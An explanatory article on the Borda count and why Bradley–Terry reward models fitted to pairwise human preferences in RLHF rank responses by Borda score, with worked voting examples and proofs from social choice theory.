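# The Borda count in reward learning: why linear rewards cannot reproduce it and why it is hard to use

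## What are the Borda count and preference-based reward learning?

The Borda count is a voting method. Each voter ranks the candidates, each place in a ranking is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Preference-based reward learning is a machine learning technique in which people compare an AI system's outputs two at a time and developers fit a scoring function, called the reward, to those comparisons. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to shape how chatbots respond. Both procedures turn the preferences of many people into a single ordering, which is why results about voting bear on reward learning.

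### The Borda count

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, the people who express preferences are called voters and the options are called candidates. A ranking lists the candidates from best to worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it orders any two different candidates, never places a candidate above itself, and places A above C if it places A above B and B above C. A profile is the collection of all voters' rankings. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a group decision, which may be one winner or a whole ranking.

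In a Borda count with m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. A candidate's Borda score is its total over all voters, and the rule ranks the candidates by score.

The same number comes out of a different calculation. Take a candidate a, and for every other candidate b count the voters who rank a above b. Call this count n(a, b). Then

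Borda(a) = the sum of n(a, b) over all candidates b other than a.

Scoring by position and counting head-to-head votes give the same result because a candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of candidates ranked below it. Suppose a voter ranks A above B above C. By position, A gets two points, B one and C none. In head-to-head contests, A gets two votes from this ballot (against B and against C), B gets one (against C) and C gets none. Since the two calculations agree on every ballot, they also agree on the total.

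*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters that is useful for checking this. Four voters rank the candidates A > B > C, four rank them A > C > B, nine rank them B > C > A, four rank them C > A > B, and two rank them C > B > A.

| Candidate | Points by position | Votes in head-to-head contests | Borda score |
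|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 first places × 2, plus 4 second places | 12 against B, plus 8 against C | 20 |
| B | 9 first places × 2, plus 6 second places | 11 against A, plus 13 against C | 24 |
| C | 6 first places × 2, plus 13 second places | 15 against A, plus 10 against B | 25 |

C comes first by a single point, although it has the fewest first places.

Dividing each score by the number of voters times m − 1 (here 46) keeps the order the same and gives an average win rate, which is about 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A. This form is the most useful for reward learning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the Borda score of a response as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The score therefore depends on which pool the alternatives are drawn from.

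The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count in the eighteenth century and pointed out the equivalence himself. Nicholas of Cusa had already proposed the same scheme in the 1430s for electing the Holy Roman Emperor, according to *Social Choice in Medieval Europe* by McLean, Lorrey and Colomer.

### Reward learning from human feedback

After pre-training alone, a language model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers want it to stop after the answer. They also want tone, tact and judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. People are much better at recognising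 a good response than at specifying one, and RLHF makes use of this.

Lambert divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. These steps were nearly the whole method behind the first ChatGPT. The procedure is now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and is used mainly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

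*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of preference data. In the prompt, a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and supplies a draft. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." An annotator marks the polite one as better. This adds an entry to the dataset consisting of the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. The entry doesn't include a score or show how much better the polite response was.

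The reward model is a function r that assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry (BT) model:

P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator who sees both responses to x prefers y₁. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number z to a number between 0 and 1, and e is the base of the natural logarithm. If the two responses have equal rewards, the probability is one half. If the reward of y₁ is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

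In the original version of this formula, as Lambert describes it, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning a comparison is its share of the two items' combined strength. The reward is the logarithm of the strength. Zeng and colleagues instead derive the formula from noisy perception. An annotator perceives each item's reward plus a random error and picks the item with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the BT formula.

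Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, a measure of how badly the model fits, and each comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = log(1 + e^(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

Here log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by 2. The logistic loss is the total over the dataset. Minimising it raises the rewards of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Once the reward orders a pair correctly, widening the margin further reduces the loss by less and less.

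Developers sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability from one response to another, so how the reward model ranks responses matters in practice.

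### Why one reward for many people is a kind of vote

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are judgements, made under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The BT formula doesn't account for who the annotators are, and it treats their disagreement as noise around one shared score. This is a fair description of annotators who sometimes misread a response, but a poor one of annotators who want different things.

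If there are only two responses and 60% of comparisons favour y₁ over y₂, the best-fitting reward puts y₁ ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator leans towards y₁ but sometimes chooses y₂, or 60% of annotators firmly prefer y₁ and 40% firmly prefer y₂. The reward therefore doesn't show whether the annotators share an opinion or a majority has outvoted a minority.

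With three or more responses, the fit may have to depart from part of the data, and how it does so is no longer obvious. The 23 voters give an example if A, B and C are treated as responses to one prompt. Twelve of the voters prefer A to B, thirteen prefer B to C, and fifteen prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. An exact BT fit would need r(A) − r(B) = log(12/11) ≈ 0.09, r(B) − r(C) = log(13/10) ≈ 0.26 and r(C) − r(A) = log(15/8) ≈ 0.63. No rewards can satisfy all three equations, because the three differences always add up to zero and the required values add up to 0.98. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses sums of this kind to derive, under a mild bound on the rewards, a minimum loss that fitting cannot remove.

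Something has to give, then, and what gives depends on the rule. On these same ballots, as Conitzer and colleagues show, the Borda count returns the order C, B, A. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, returns A, B, C. The ranked pairs method, which accepts majority verdicts from the largest margin downwards and skips any that would complete a circle, returns B, C, A. Each candidate wins under one of the three. A developer who fits a single reward to these voters is also choosing among such outcomes, through the loss function, and probably without thinking of it as a choice. (Under idealised conditions the logistic loss happens to select the Borda order.)

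The comparison with voting is imperfect because voters usually face a short list and can rank all of it, while an annotator sees only a few pairs from an effectively unlimited supply of responses. More importantly, a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, whereas an election only has to rank the candidates who stood.

### Feature vectors and linear rewards

To score unseen responses, a reward model needs some description of a response that carries over from one to another. A feature vector is such a description: a fixed list of d numbers that represents a candidate. A linear reward multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write this as

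r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x_c₁ + … + θ_d x_cd,

where x_c is the feature vector of candidate c, θ is the list of weights (the parameter vector), and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is just the sum on the right. Suppose that the first feature measures politeness and the second length, and that the weights are 2 and −1. A response with features (3, 1) then has reward 5, and one with features (1, 0) has reward 2.

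Real features rarely have such clear meanings. A typical reward model is a language model with its last stage replaced. It converts the prompt and response into a long vector, called an embedding, and a small final layer converts the embedding into one number. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, start from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and compute the score from the network's internal representation of the last token of the response. If the final layer is linear and developers freeze everything before it, the embedding is a feature vector and the reward is linear in the sense above. Developers often train the embedding too, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case of a more general restriction.

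Under this restriction, responses no longer have scores of their own. The model has d weights, however many responses there are, and changing a weight to raise one response's score also changes the score of every other response that shares the feature. This lets the model generalise from the pairs that annotators compared to the ones they did not, but it also means that the model may be unable to represent some orderings of the responses.

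### The claim about the Borda count

Ge and colleagues judge reward learning by the standards of social choice theory. In discussing related work, they credit the Borda count with strong guarantees in ordinary voting, including Pareto optimality (if every voter ranks a above b, so does the result). But they set it aside in one sentence, without proof or further argument, saying that it "cannot be realized as a linear rank aggregation rule" and is "arguably impractical" for RLHF. A linear rank aggregation rule is a voting rule that always returns a ranking that some linear reward can produce.

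The claim that linear rewards cannot reproduce the Borda count is mathematical, so it needs a different kind of support from the claim that the count is hard to use. One example is enough to prove it: a set of feature vectors and a profile for which no choice of weights puts the candidates in Borda order. A linear reward can still match the Borda count in some cases. If every candidate had a feature that no other candidate had, for example, the weights could produce any order. But no linear rule matches it in every case, and cheaper data or better annotators would not change that.

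Calling the Borda count "impractical" is a judgement, hence the word "arguably". It depends on how many comparisons the Borda count needs, what they cost, and whether people would want a language model trained towards the response with the highest Borda score. This judgement doesn't follow from the mathematical statement about linear rewards. A reward model flexible enough to give each response its own score would avoid the linearity problem, but its developers would still have to pay for the comparisons.

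## What does the Borda count guarantee, and when does it override a majority?

Ge and colleagues judge voting rules mainly by two properties. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, which protects unanimous preferences, but fails pairwise majority consistency, which protects majority preferences. Both facts have short proofs. Voting theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether failing to protect majority preferences is a defect.

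### Unanimous preferences

Pareto optimality (PO) requires the result to rank a above b if every voter does. The Borda count satisfies PO. On a ballot that ranks a above b, b and every candidate below b are also below a, so a gets at least one more point than b. If all n ballots rank a above b, a finishes at least n points ahead.

According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method meets this requirement, but other procedures can violate it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates B > D > C > A, A > B > D > C and C > A > B > D. All three prefer B to D. But a chair who holds votes on one pair at a time, dropping the loser after each, can get D elected, because A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each by two votes to one. On the same ballots, the Borda scores are 6 for B, 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for D. B is directly above D on every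 ballot, so it gets one more point than D from each voter.

### Majority preferences

A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC) if it outputs the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates, whenever such a ranking exists. For linear rank aggregation rules, Ge and colleagues require this only when some linear reward can produce that majority ranking. The candidate at the top of the majority ranking is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote.

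Five voters are enough to show that the Borda count fails PMC. Three rank the candidates A > B > C, and two rank them B > C > A.

| Candidate | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 20% |

Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so PMC requires the order A, B, C. The Borda order is instead B, A, C, which puts A second although three of the five voters rank it first.

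The Borda count can override a majority much larger than three in five. Suppose there are m candidates, a fraction p of the voters rank A first and B second, and the rest rank B first and A last. Then A averages p(m − 1) points per voter and B averages p(m − 2) + (1 − p)(m − 1). B is ahead whenever p is less than (m − 1)/m. With three candidates, B wins unless at least two thirds of the voters put A first. With ten candidates the threshold is 90%, and with a hundred it is 99%. A prompt can easily have a hundred possible responses, though elections rarely have that many candidates.

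One might blame the way Borda spaces its points. In the five-voter profile, A would win under any scheme that made a first place worth more than three times a second place (with nothing for last). Plurality rule, which counts only first places, is the extreme case. But other spacings have the same problem on other profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives one that the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival, published in 1785:

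| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 29 | B > A > C |
| 10 | B > C > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places, so any rule that awards more points for first place than for second puts B ahead of A. Every rule that scores by position, including the Borda count, can override a majority in this way. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any number of candidates m ≥ 3, there is a profile with a Condorcet winner that every such rule places below at least m − 2 other candidates.

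### What survives of majority rule

The Borda count still respects majorities to some extent, and the easiest way to see how far is to rewrite the score. Define the margin of a over b as the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Add up a's margins over all the other candidates and call the total β(a). Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, call this the symmetric Borda score. With n voters and m candidates,

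β(a) = 2 × Borda(a) − n(m − 1),

so β ranks the candidates exactly as the usual points do. Its advantage is that the β scores of all the candidates add up to zero, because a's margin over b cancels b's margin over a. The average is therefore zero too. In the five-voter profile the scores are +2 for A, +4 for B and −6 for C.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other candidate, so its β is positive, its score is above average, and it never comes last. A Condorcet loser, which loses to every other candidate by majority, has only negative margins, so its score is below average and it never comes first. A Condorcet winner therefore always finishes above a Condorcet loser. For three candidates with the majority order A, B, C, the Borda count can swap A with B or B with C, but it always keeps A above C.

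With more candidates the first guarantee is rather weak, because the Condorcet winner can finish second to last. Fishburn's theorem shows that in some profiles at least m − 2 candidates finish above the Condorcet winner, and the argument from margins rules out any more.

The guarantee never to elect a Condorcet loser is more distinctive. Plurality rule lacks it, as Borda observed. If one voter ranks the candidates A > B > C, seven rank them A > C > B, seven B > C > A and six C > B > A, then A wins under plurality with eight first places, although B and C each beat A head-to-head by 13 votes to 8. The Borda scores are 26 for C, 21 for B and 16 for A. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) cites a proof by Okamoto and Sakai that the Borda count is the only scoring rule with this guarantee.

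Nanson's method, which Edward Nanson proposed in 1882, is a voting rule based on the guarantee about winners. It computes Borda scores, eliminates every candidate at or below the average, recomputes the scores among those who remain, and repeats. A Condorcet winner beats every remaining candidate head-to-head, so its score is above average in each round and it is never eliminated. On the five ballots, the average score is 5 and C is eliminated with 2. In the recount, A has three points and B has two, so A wins. Baldwin's method is similar but eliminates only the lowest scorer in each round. Marquette, Michigan, used elimination by Borda scores in municipal elections until its repeal in 1933, which Goto and Nakada attribute to the complexity and cost of counting.

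So it is easy to repair the Borda count if the only aim is to elect Condorcet winners. But under Nanson's method, a candidate can lose because some voters moved it up their ballots, which can't happen under the Borda count. Nanson's method also lacks the property that theorists have used most often to justify the Borda count.

### Merging electorates

That property is reinforcement, which some authors call consistency. Suppose two electorates vote on the same candidates and some candidates win in both. Reinforcement requires that exactly those candidates win when the electorates merge. The Borda count satisfies it because scores add, so a candidate with the highest total in each electorate also has the highest total in the merged one.

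In 1974 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies reinforcement and three milder conditions. Neutrality means renaming the candidates only renames the result. Faithfulness means a lone voter gets their first choice. Cancellation means that if every pair of candidates is tied head-to-head, all the candidates tie. Goto and Nakada describe a version for complete rankings, which Nitzan and Rubinstein proved in 1981.

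Reinforcement and cancellation are the main properties that distinguish Borda from other voting rules. Young showed in 1975 that reinforcement, together with equal treatment of voters and of candidates, leads to scoring rules in general, and that cancellation then narrows these to Borda. Suppose one voter ranks A > B > C and another ranks C > B > A. Every pair is tied one vote to one, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each get the points for one first place and one last place, while B gets the points for two second places. These totals are equal only if second place is worth exactly halfway between first and last, which is Borda's spacing. Plurality rule violates cancellation here because it gives A and C a point each and B nothing.

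Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can't satisfy reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a short proof by William Zwicker, which uses two districts:

| District | Ballots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × A > B > C, 2 × B > C > A, 2 × C > A > B |
| 2 | 1 × A > B > C, 2 × B > A > C |

Suppose a rule always elects the Condorcet winner and satisfies reinforcement. B is the Condorcet winner in district 2, so B alone wins there. If B were also among the winners in district 1, reinforcement would make B the sole winner of the merged districts. But the rule has to elect A there, because A beats both B and C by five votes to four. Hence B can't be among the winners in district 1. The votes in district 1 are symmetric among the three candidates, so the same argument with the names rotated rules out A and C, leaving no winner. The Borda count gives every candidate six points in district 1 and elects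 B in the merged districts, with 11 points to A's 10.

This conflict concerns winners, but reward learning produces a ranking, and Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict for rankings. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual pairwise preferences. On the five ballots, the order A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise preferences and B, A, C with 10, so Kemeny's rule returns the majority order, as it does whenever one exists. It also satisfies reinforcement for complete rankings, meaning that if two electorates both produce the same ranking, so do the two combined. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that scoring rules satisfy reinforcement for winners as well, whereas Kemeny's rule does not. Kemeny's rule is also computationally intractable when there are many candidates. (The Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat by majority,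 is easy to compute and also satisfies PMC.) Young's theorem is therefore a good argument for using the Borda count to choose the top response, but a weaker one for using it to rank all the responses.

### Irrelevant alternatives

Another objection to the Borda count comes from Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the collective order of a and b to depend only on how each voter orders a and b, not on where voters rank a third candidate c.

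A small change to the five-voter profile shows that the Borda count fails IIA. Suppose the two voters who ranked the candidates B > C > A vote B > A > C instead. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but the scores are now 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, so A has overtaken B. Moving C on two ballots was enough to make the Borda count follow the majority for A, which it overrode in the original profile.

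Failing IIA is common. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more candidates, the only rules that turn every possible profile into a ranking and satisfy both PO and IIA are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies IIA but doesn't always yield a ranking, because majorities can form a cycle.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is too strong. In his view, the good reason for wanting it is to prevent spoilers. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 35% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Under plurality rule Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win with 60%. Rubio therefore spoils the election for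 Kasich. IIA would prevent this, but so would a weaker condition.

Maskin's modified IIA applies only when two profiles agree on two things. Each voter must order x and y the same way in both, and each voter must also place the same number of candidates between x and y in both. The rule must then order x and y the same way in both. Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, before or after the change, so modified IIA still rules out plurality. (It doesn't rule out every effect of adding candidates: near-duplicates can still change a Borda result.)

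The Borda count satisfies modified IIA because the difference in points between x and y on a ballot is one more than the number of candidates between them. If that number stays the same on every ballot, so does the difference between their total scores. The change to the five-voter profile moved C from between B and A to below both, so modified IIA allows the result to change.

Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA together with six other conditions. The rule must accept every possible profile, treat voters equally, and treat candidates equally. If x rises relative to y on some ballots, x must not fall relative to y in the result, and any tie between them must break in favour of x. If separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, its top candidate must also come top when the groups merge. This condition is much weaker than Young's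 reinforcement. Finally, a small enough change in the proportions of voters must not overturn a strict preference in the result. Nearly all familiar rules satisfy these six conditions, so modified IIA distinguishes the Borda count from them. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, measured in proportions instead of whole numbers, and Maskin leaves open how far the theorem extends to finitely many voters.

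Part of the proof shows where Borda's weights come from. Suppose a third of the voters rank x > y > z, a third z > x > y, and a third y > z > x. Any rule that treats voters and candidates equally must leave x and y tied. If it placed x above y, by symmetry it would also place y above z and z above x, which is impossible in a ranking. Two thirds of the voters place x directly above y, and one third place y two positions above x. By modified IIA, any other profile with the same gaps between x and y must also leave them tied. A gap of two places therefore counts exactly twice as much as a gap of one, which gives the same two-thirds threshold as the calculation for three candidates above.

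### What a gap in rank reveals

Maskin lets the candidates ranked between x and y count because they carry information about how strongly a voter prefers x to y. Rankings don't record that strength directly, but an outside observer can infer something about it from the rankings alone. Asking voters to report it on a scale would invite exaggeration.

Suppose a voter assigns each of the candidates x, y and z a utility, a number expressing how good that candidate is for them. An observer doesn't know these numbers and has no reason to think that any candidate differs systematically from the others. The joint distribution of the three utilities is therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping the candidates' names leaves it unchanged. Maskin shows that the expected distance between the utilities of x and y is then larger if the voter ranks z between them than if the voter doesn't.

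To see why, take any three utility values r > t > s. By exchangeability, all six ways of assigning them to x, y and z are equally likely. If z has the middle value, x and y are r − s apart. If z has the lowest value, they are r − t apart, and if it has the highest, they are t − s apart. Both are smaller than r − s. This is true for every set of three values, so it is also true on average.

The argument shows that a two-place gap indicates a stronger preference than a one-place gap, but not that the preference is twice as strong, as the Borda count requires. The ratio depends on the distribution of utilities. If the utilities of three options are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected values of the best, middle and worst are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are equally spaced, so ranking by Borda score is the same as ranking by expected total utility. If voters tend to love their first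 choice and care little about the rest, the spacing is unequal and the two rankings can differ.

Exchangeability is an assumption too. It fails if the observer knows, for example, that z is a slightly reworded copy of x, because the voter would then usually rank z next to x, whatever they thought of y. Maskin defends the assumption by arguing that societies choose a voting rule before they know who the candidates will be. A similar defence applies in reward learning. If a developer draws several responses to one prompt independently from the same language model, an annotator's utilities for them are exchangeable before anyone reads them.

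### Should A or B win?

The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who favour the Borda winner.

A Condorcet supporter objects to electing B in the five-voter profile because three of the five would vote to replace B with A, whereas no other candidate could beat A head to head. It also seems strange that B's victory depends on C, whom nobody ranks first and everybody ranks below B. With C off the ballot, A wins by three votes to two.

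A Borda supporter replies that all five voters rank B first or second, while two rank A last. If B wins, the three A supporters each get an option one place below their favorite, for a total of three places. If A wins, the two B supporters each get an option two places below their favorite, for a total of four. The difference is B's one-point lead. On this view, C matters only as evidence of how much the two B supporters dislike A.

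Saari offers another argument for Borda, based on Condorcet's own example of 81 voters. He first removes ten voters with each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each candidate is first, second and last equally often on these 30 ballots, so Saari treats them as cancelling out. He then removes one voter with each of the rankings A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C for the same reason. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 rank B > A > C and 20 rank A > B > C, so B is the clear choice. A's majority of one over B in the full electorate came entirely from the 33 removed voters, who prefer A to B by 21 to 12.

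A Condorcet supporter can accept that those 33 voters are tied over which of the three candidates is best but deny that they are tied between A and B, since 21 of them prefer A to B. The two sides disagree about whether one may discard such a group when the other voters have effectively narrowed the choice to A and B. The same disagreement arises in the two-district proof, where district 1 is a balanced group of this kind. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have shown that a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot ignore balanced groups in the way Saari wants.

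Suppose two thirds of the voters rank A > B > C and one third rank B > C > A. The gaps between A and B are the same as in the balanced three-way cycle, so modified IIA, combined with equal treatment, requires A and B to tie even though two thirds of the voters put A first. Many people would find that hard to accept, and those who do have a reason to reject modified IIA, and with it Maskin's theorem.

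Knowing how much voters care about each place would help to settle the matter in a particular case. Suppose the utilities of different voters are comparable, and that on average a voter's first choice is better than their second by t and their second is better than their third by b. In the five-voter profile, if A is chosen over B, the three A supporters gain 3t in total and the other two voters lose 2(t + b). B is therefore better for the group if t is less than 2b, which includes the case of equal spacing, and A is better if voters care enough about their first choice that t is greater than 2b.

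Ordinary comparison data can't determine t and b, because annotators record only which response they prefer. Requiring PMC, as Ge and colleagues do, amounts to ignoring strength of preference. That is easier to defend for a political election, where each citizen has an equal claim to decide, than for a chatbot's answers, where a developer may reasonably care how bad a response is for the people who dislike it. Maskin similarly argues that even if strength of preference has no place in political elections, it is central to welfare economics, where the candidates are policies.

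## When does standard reward learning rank responses by Borda score?

An ordinary BT reward fitted to the five ballots ranks B above A, as the Borda count does, although three of the five voters prefer A. This follows from a general theorem. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. If the logistic loss has a finite minimum, the rewards at that minimum rank the responses by Borda score.

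### Why the fit matches average win rates

Write p(a, b) for the fraction of annotators who prefer a to b, and r(a) for the reward of a. With every pair compared equally often, the loss is proportional to

L = −(the sum of p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all ordered pairs of different responses).

Consider how L changes with the reward of a single response a. Each opponent b contributes two terms, one for the comparisons that a wins and one for those it loses. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of log σ(−z) is −σ(z), so the derivative of the two terms together is

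−p(a, b) × (1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))) + (1 − p(a, b)) × σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b).

This is the model's predicted win rate for a against b minus the observed one. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero, so the differences cancel over all of a's opponents:

the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over b = the sum of p(a, b) over b.

Dividing by m − 1, the number of opponents, shows that each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate, which is its Borda score up to scaling. The model may predict the wrong win rate for every pair, as long as the errors for each response sum to zero.

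It remains to show that a response with a higher average win rate has a higher reward. There is a small obstacle, because a's opponents include b but not a, while b's include a but not b. The proof in Halpern and colleagues avoids it by letting each response also meet itself and counting that as a tie, which adds σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides. Now define

f(t) = the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c.

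This is the same function for every response, and f(r(a)) equals a's total observed win rate plus 1/2. Every term of f increases with t, so f does too. Hence r(a) > r(b) exactly when a has the higher Borda score, which proves the theorem. (The loss is convex, so a point where all the derivatives are zero is a minimum.)

This result depends on BT's use of the logistic function. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative to BT, uses the normal distribution instead. The derivative of its loss multiplies each difference between predicted and observed win rates by a weight that depends on the rewards, so the differences themselves no longer have to sum to zero.

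### The five-voter profile

For the five ballots, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply these win rates:

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

None of the predictions is close, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%. But each response's predicted rates have exactly the same average as its observed rates. A's predicted rates of 42% and 78% average 60%, B's average 70%, and C's average 20%.

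The fit gives B a higher reward than A, despite the majority for A over B, because a large gap between B and C best fits B's unanimous win over C, while a small gap between A and C best fits A's record against C. Forcing A and B to have equal rewards would raise the total loss over the 15 comparisons from 8.39 to 8.47, and putting A ahead would raise it further. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the candidates, and calls the result counterintuitive. A supporter of the Borda count would disagree, for the same reasons that made the choice between A and B contentious.

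Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, sampled win rates for three candidates uniformly between 50% and 100%, so that majorities always gave the order a, b, c. The BT fit departed from that order in 16.6% of cases. The theorem accounts for this rate. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which the win rates of a over b, a over c and b over c exceed one half. The Borda count puts b above a when z > 2x + y, and c above b when x > y + 2z. Each event has probability 1/12 and they can't occur together, so the exact rate is one in six. The Thurstone–Mosteller fit departed from the majority order in 17.8% of cases, which is consistent with only BT following the Borda order exactly.

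### When there is no finite minimum

If a response never loses a comparison, raising its reward always reduces the loss, so no finite reward is best. Noothigattu and colleagues give the general condition, which can be stated using a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever x beat y at least once. A finite minimum exists if and only if any two responses linked by comparisons, directly or through others, can each be reached from the other by following the arrows. If annotators have compared every pair, this condition means that no group of responses won all its comparisons with the rest.

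This condition can easily fail when annotators are unanimous. If the last two voters in the five-voter profile instead rank B > A > C, everyone puts C last, and the loss keeps falling as r(C) goes to minus infinity.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add (λ/2) times the sum of the squared rewards, where λ is a small positive number. A unique finite minimum then always exists. The derivative with respect to r(a) gains a term λr(a), so the condition at the minimum becomes

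λr(a) + f(r(a)) = 1/2 + the sum of p(a, b) over b.

The left-hand side is still a single increasing function of the reward, so the ranking is still the Borda ranking, whatever the value of λ. In the variant with C last, λ = 0.1 gives rewards of about 0.96 for A, 0.66 for B and −1.62 for C, matching the Borda scores of 8, 7 and 0. (The last inequalities in the printed proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues point the wrong way, but reversing them fixes it.)

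Stopping the fit early also ranks responses by Borda score. Suppose gradient descent starts from equal rewards and takes small steps. Whenever two responses have equal rewards, the reward of the one with the higher Borda score rises faster, so the responses stay in Borda order throughout.

### From tournaments to chatbots

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and observed win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the results came from a BT model. In a round-robin tournament, where every pair of players meets equally often, the equality implies that the ratings rank players by their number of wins.

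Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem. That version holds even if the BT model is false, which is essential when the comparisons come from people who disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. A reward model trained on these choices has to average over the hidden context, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda count.

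Averaging utilities can give a different answer. In one of their examples, most users of a college-application chatbot come from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, helps a minority a great deal and slightly annoys everyone else. Including it gives higher expected utility, but leaving it out wins more comparisons.

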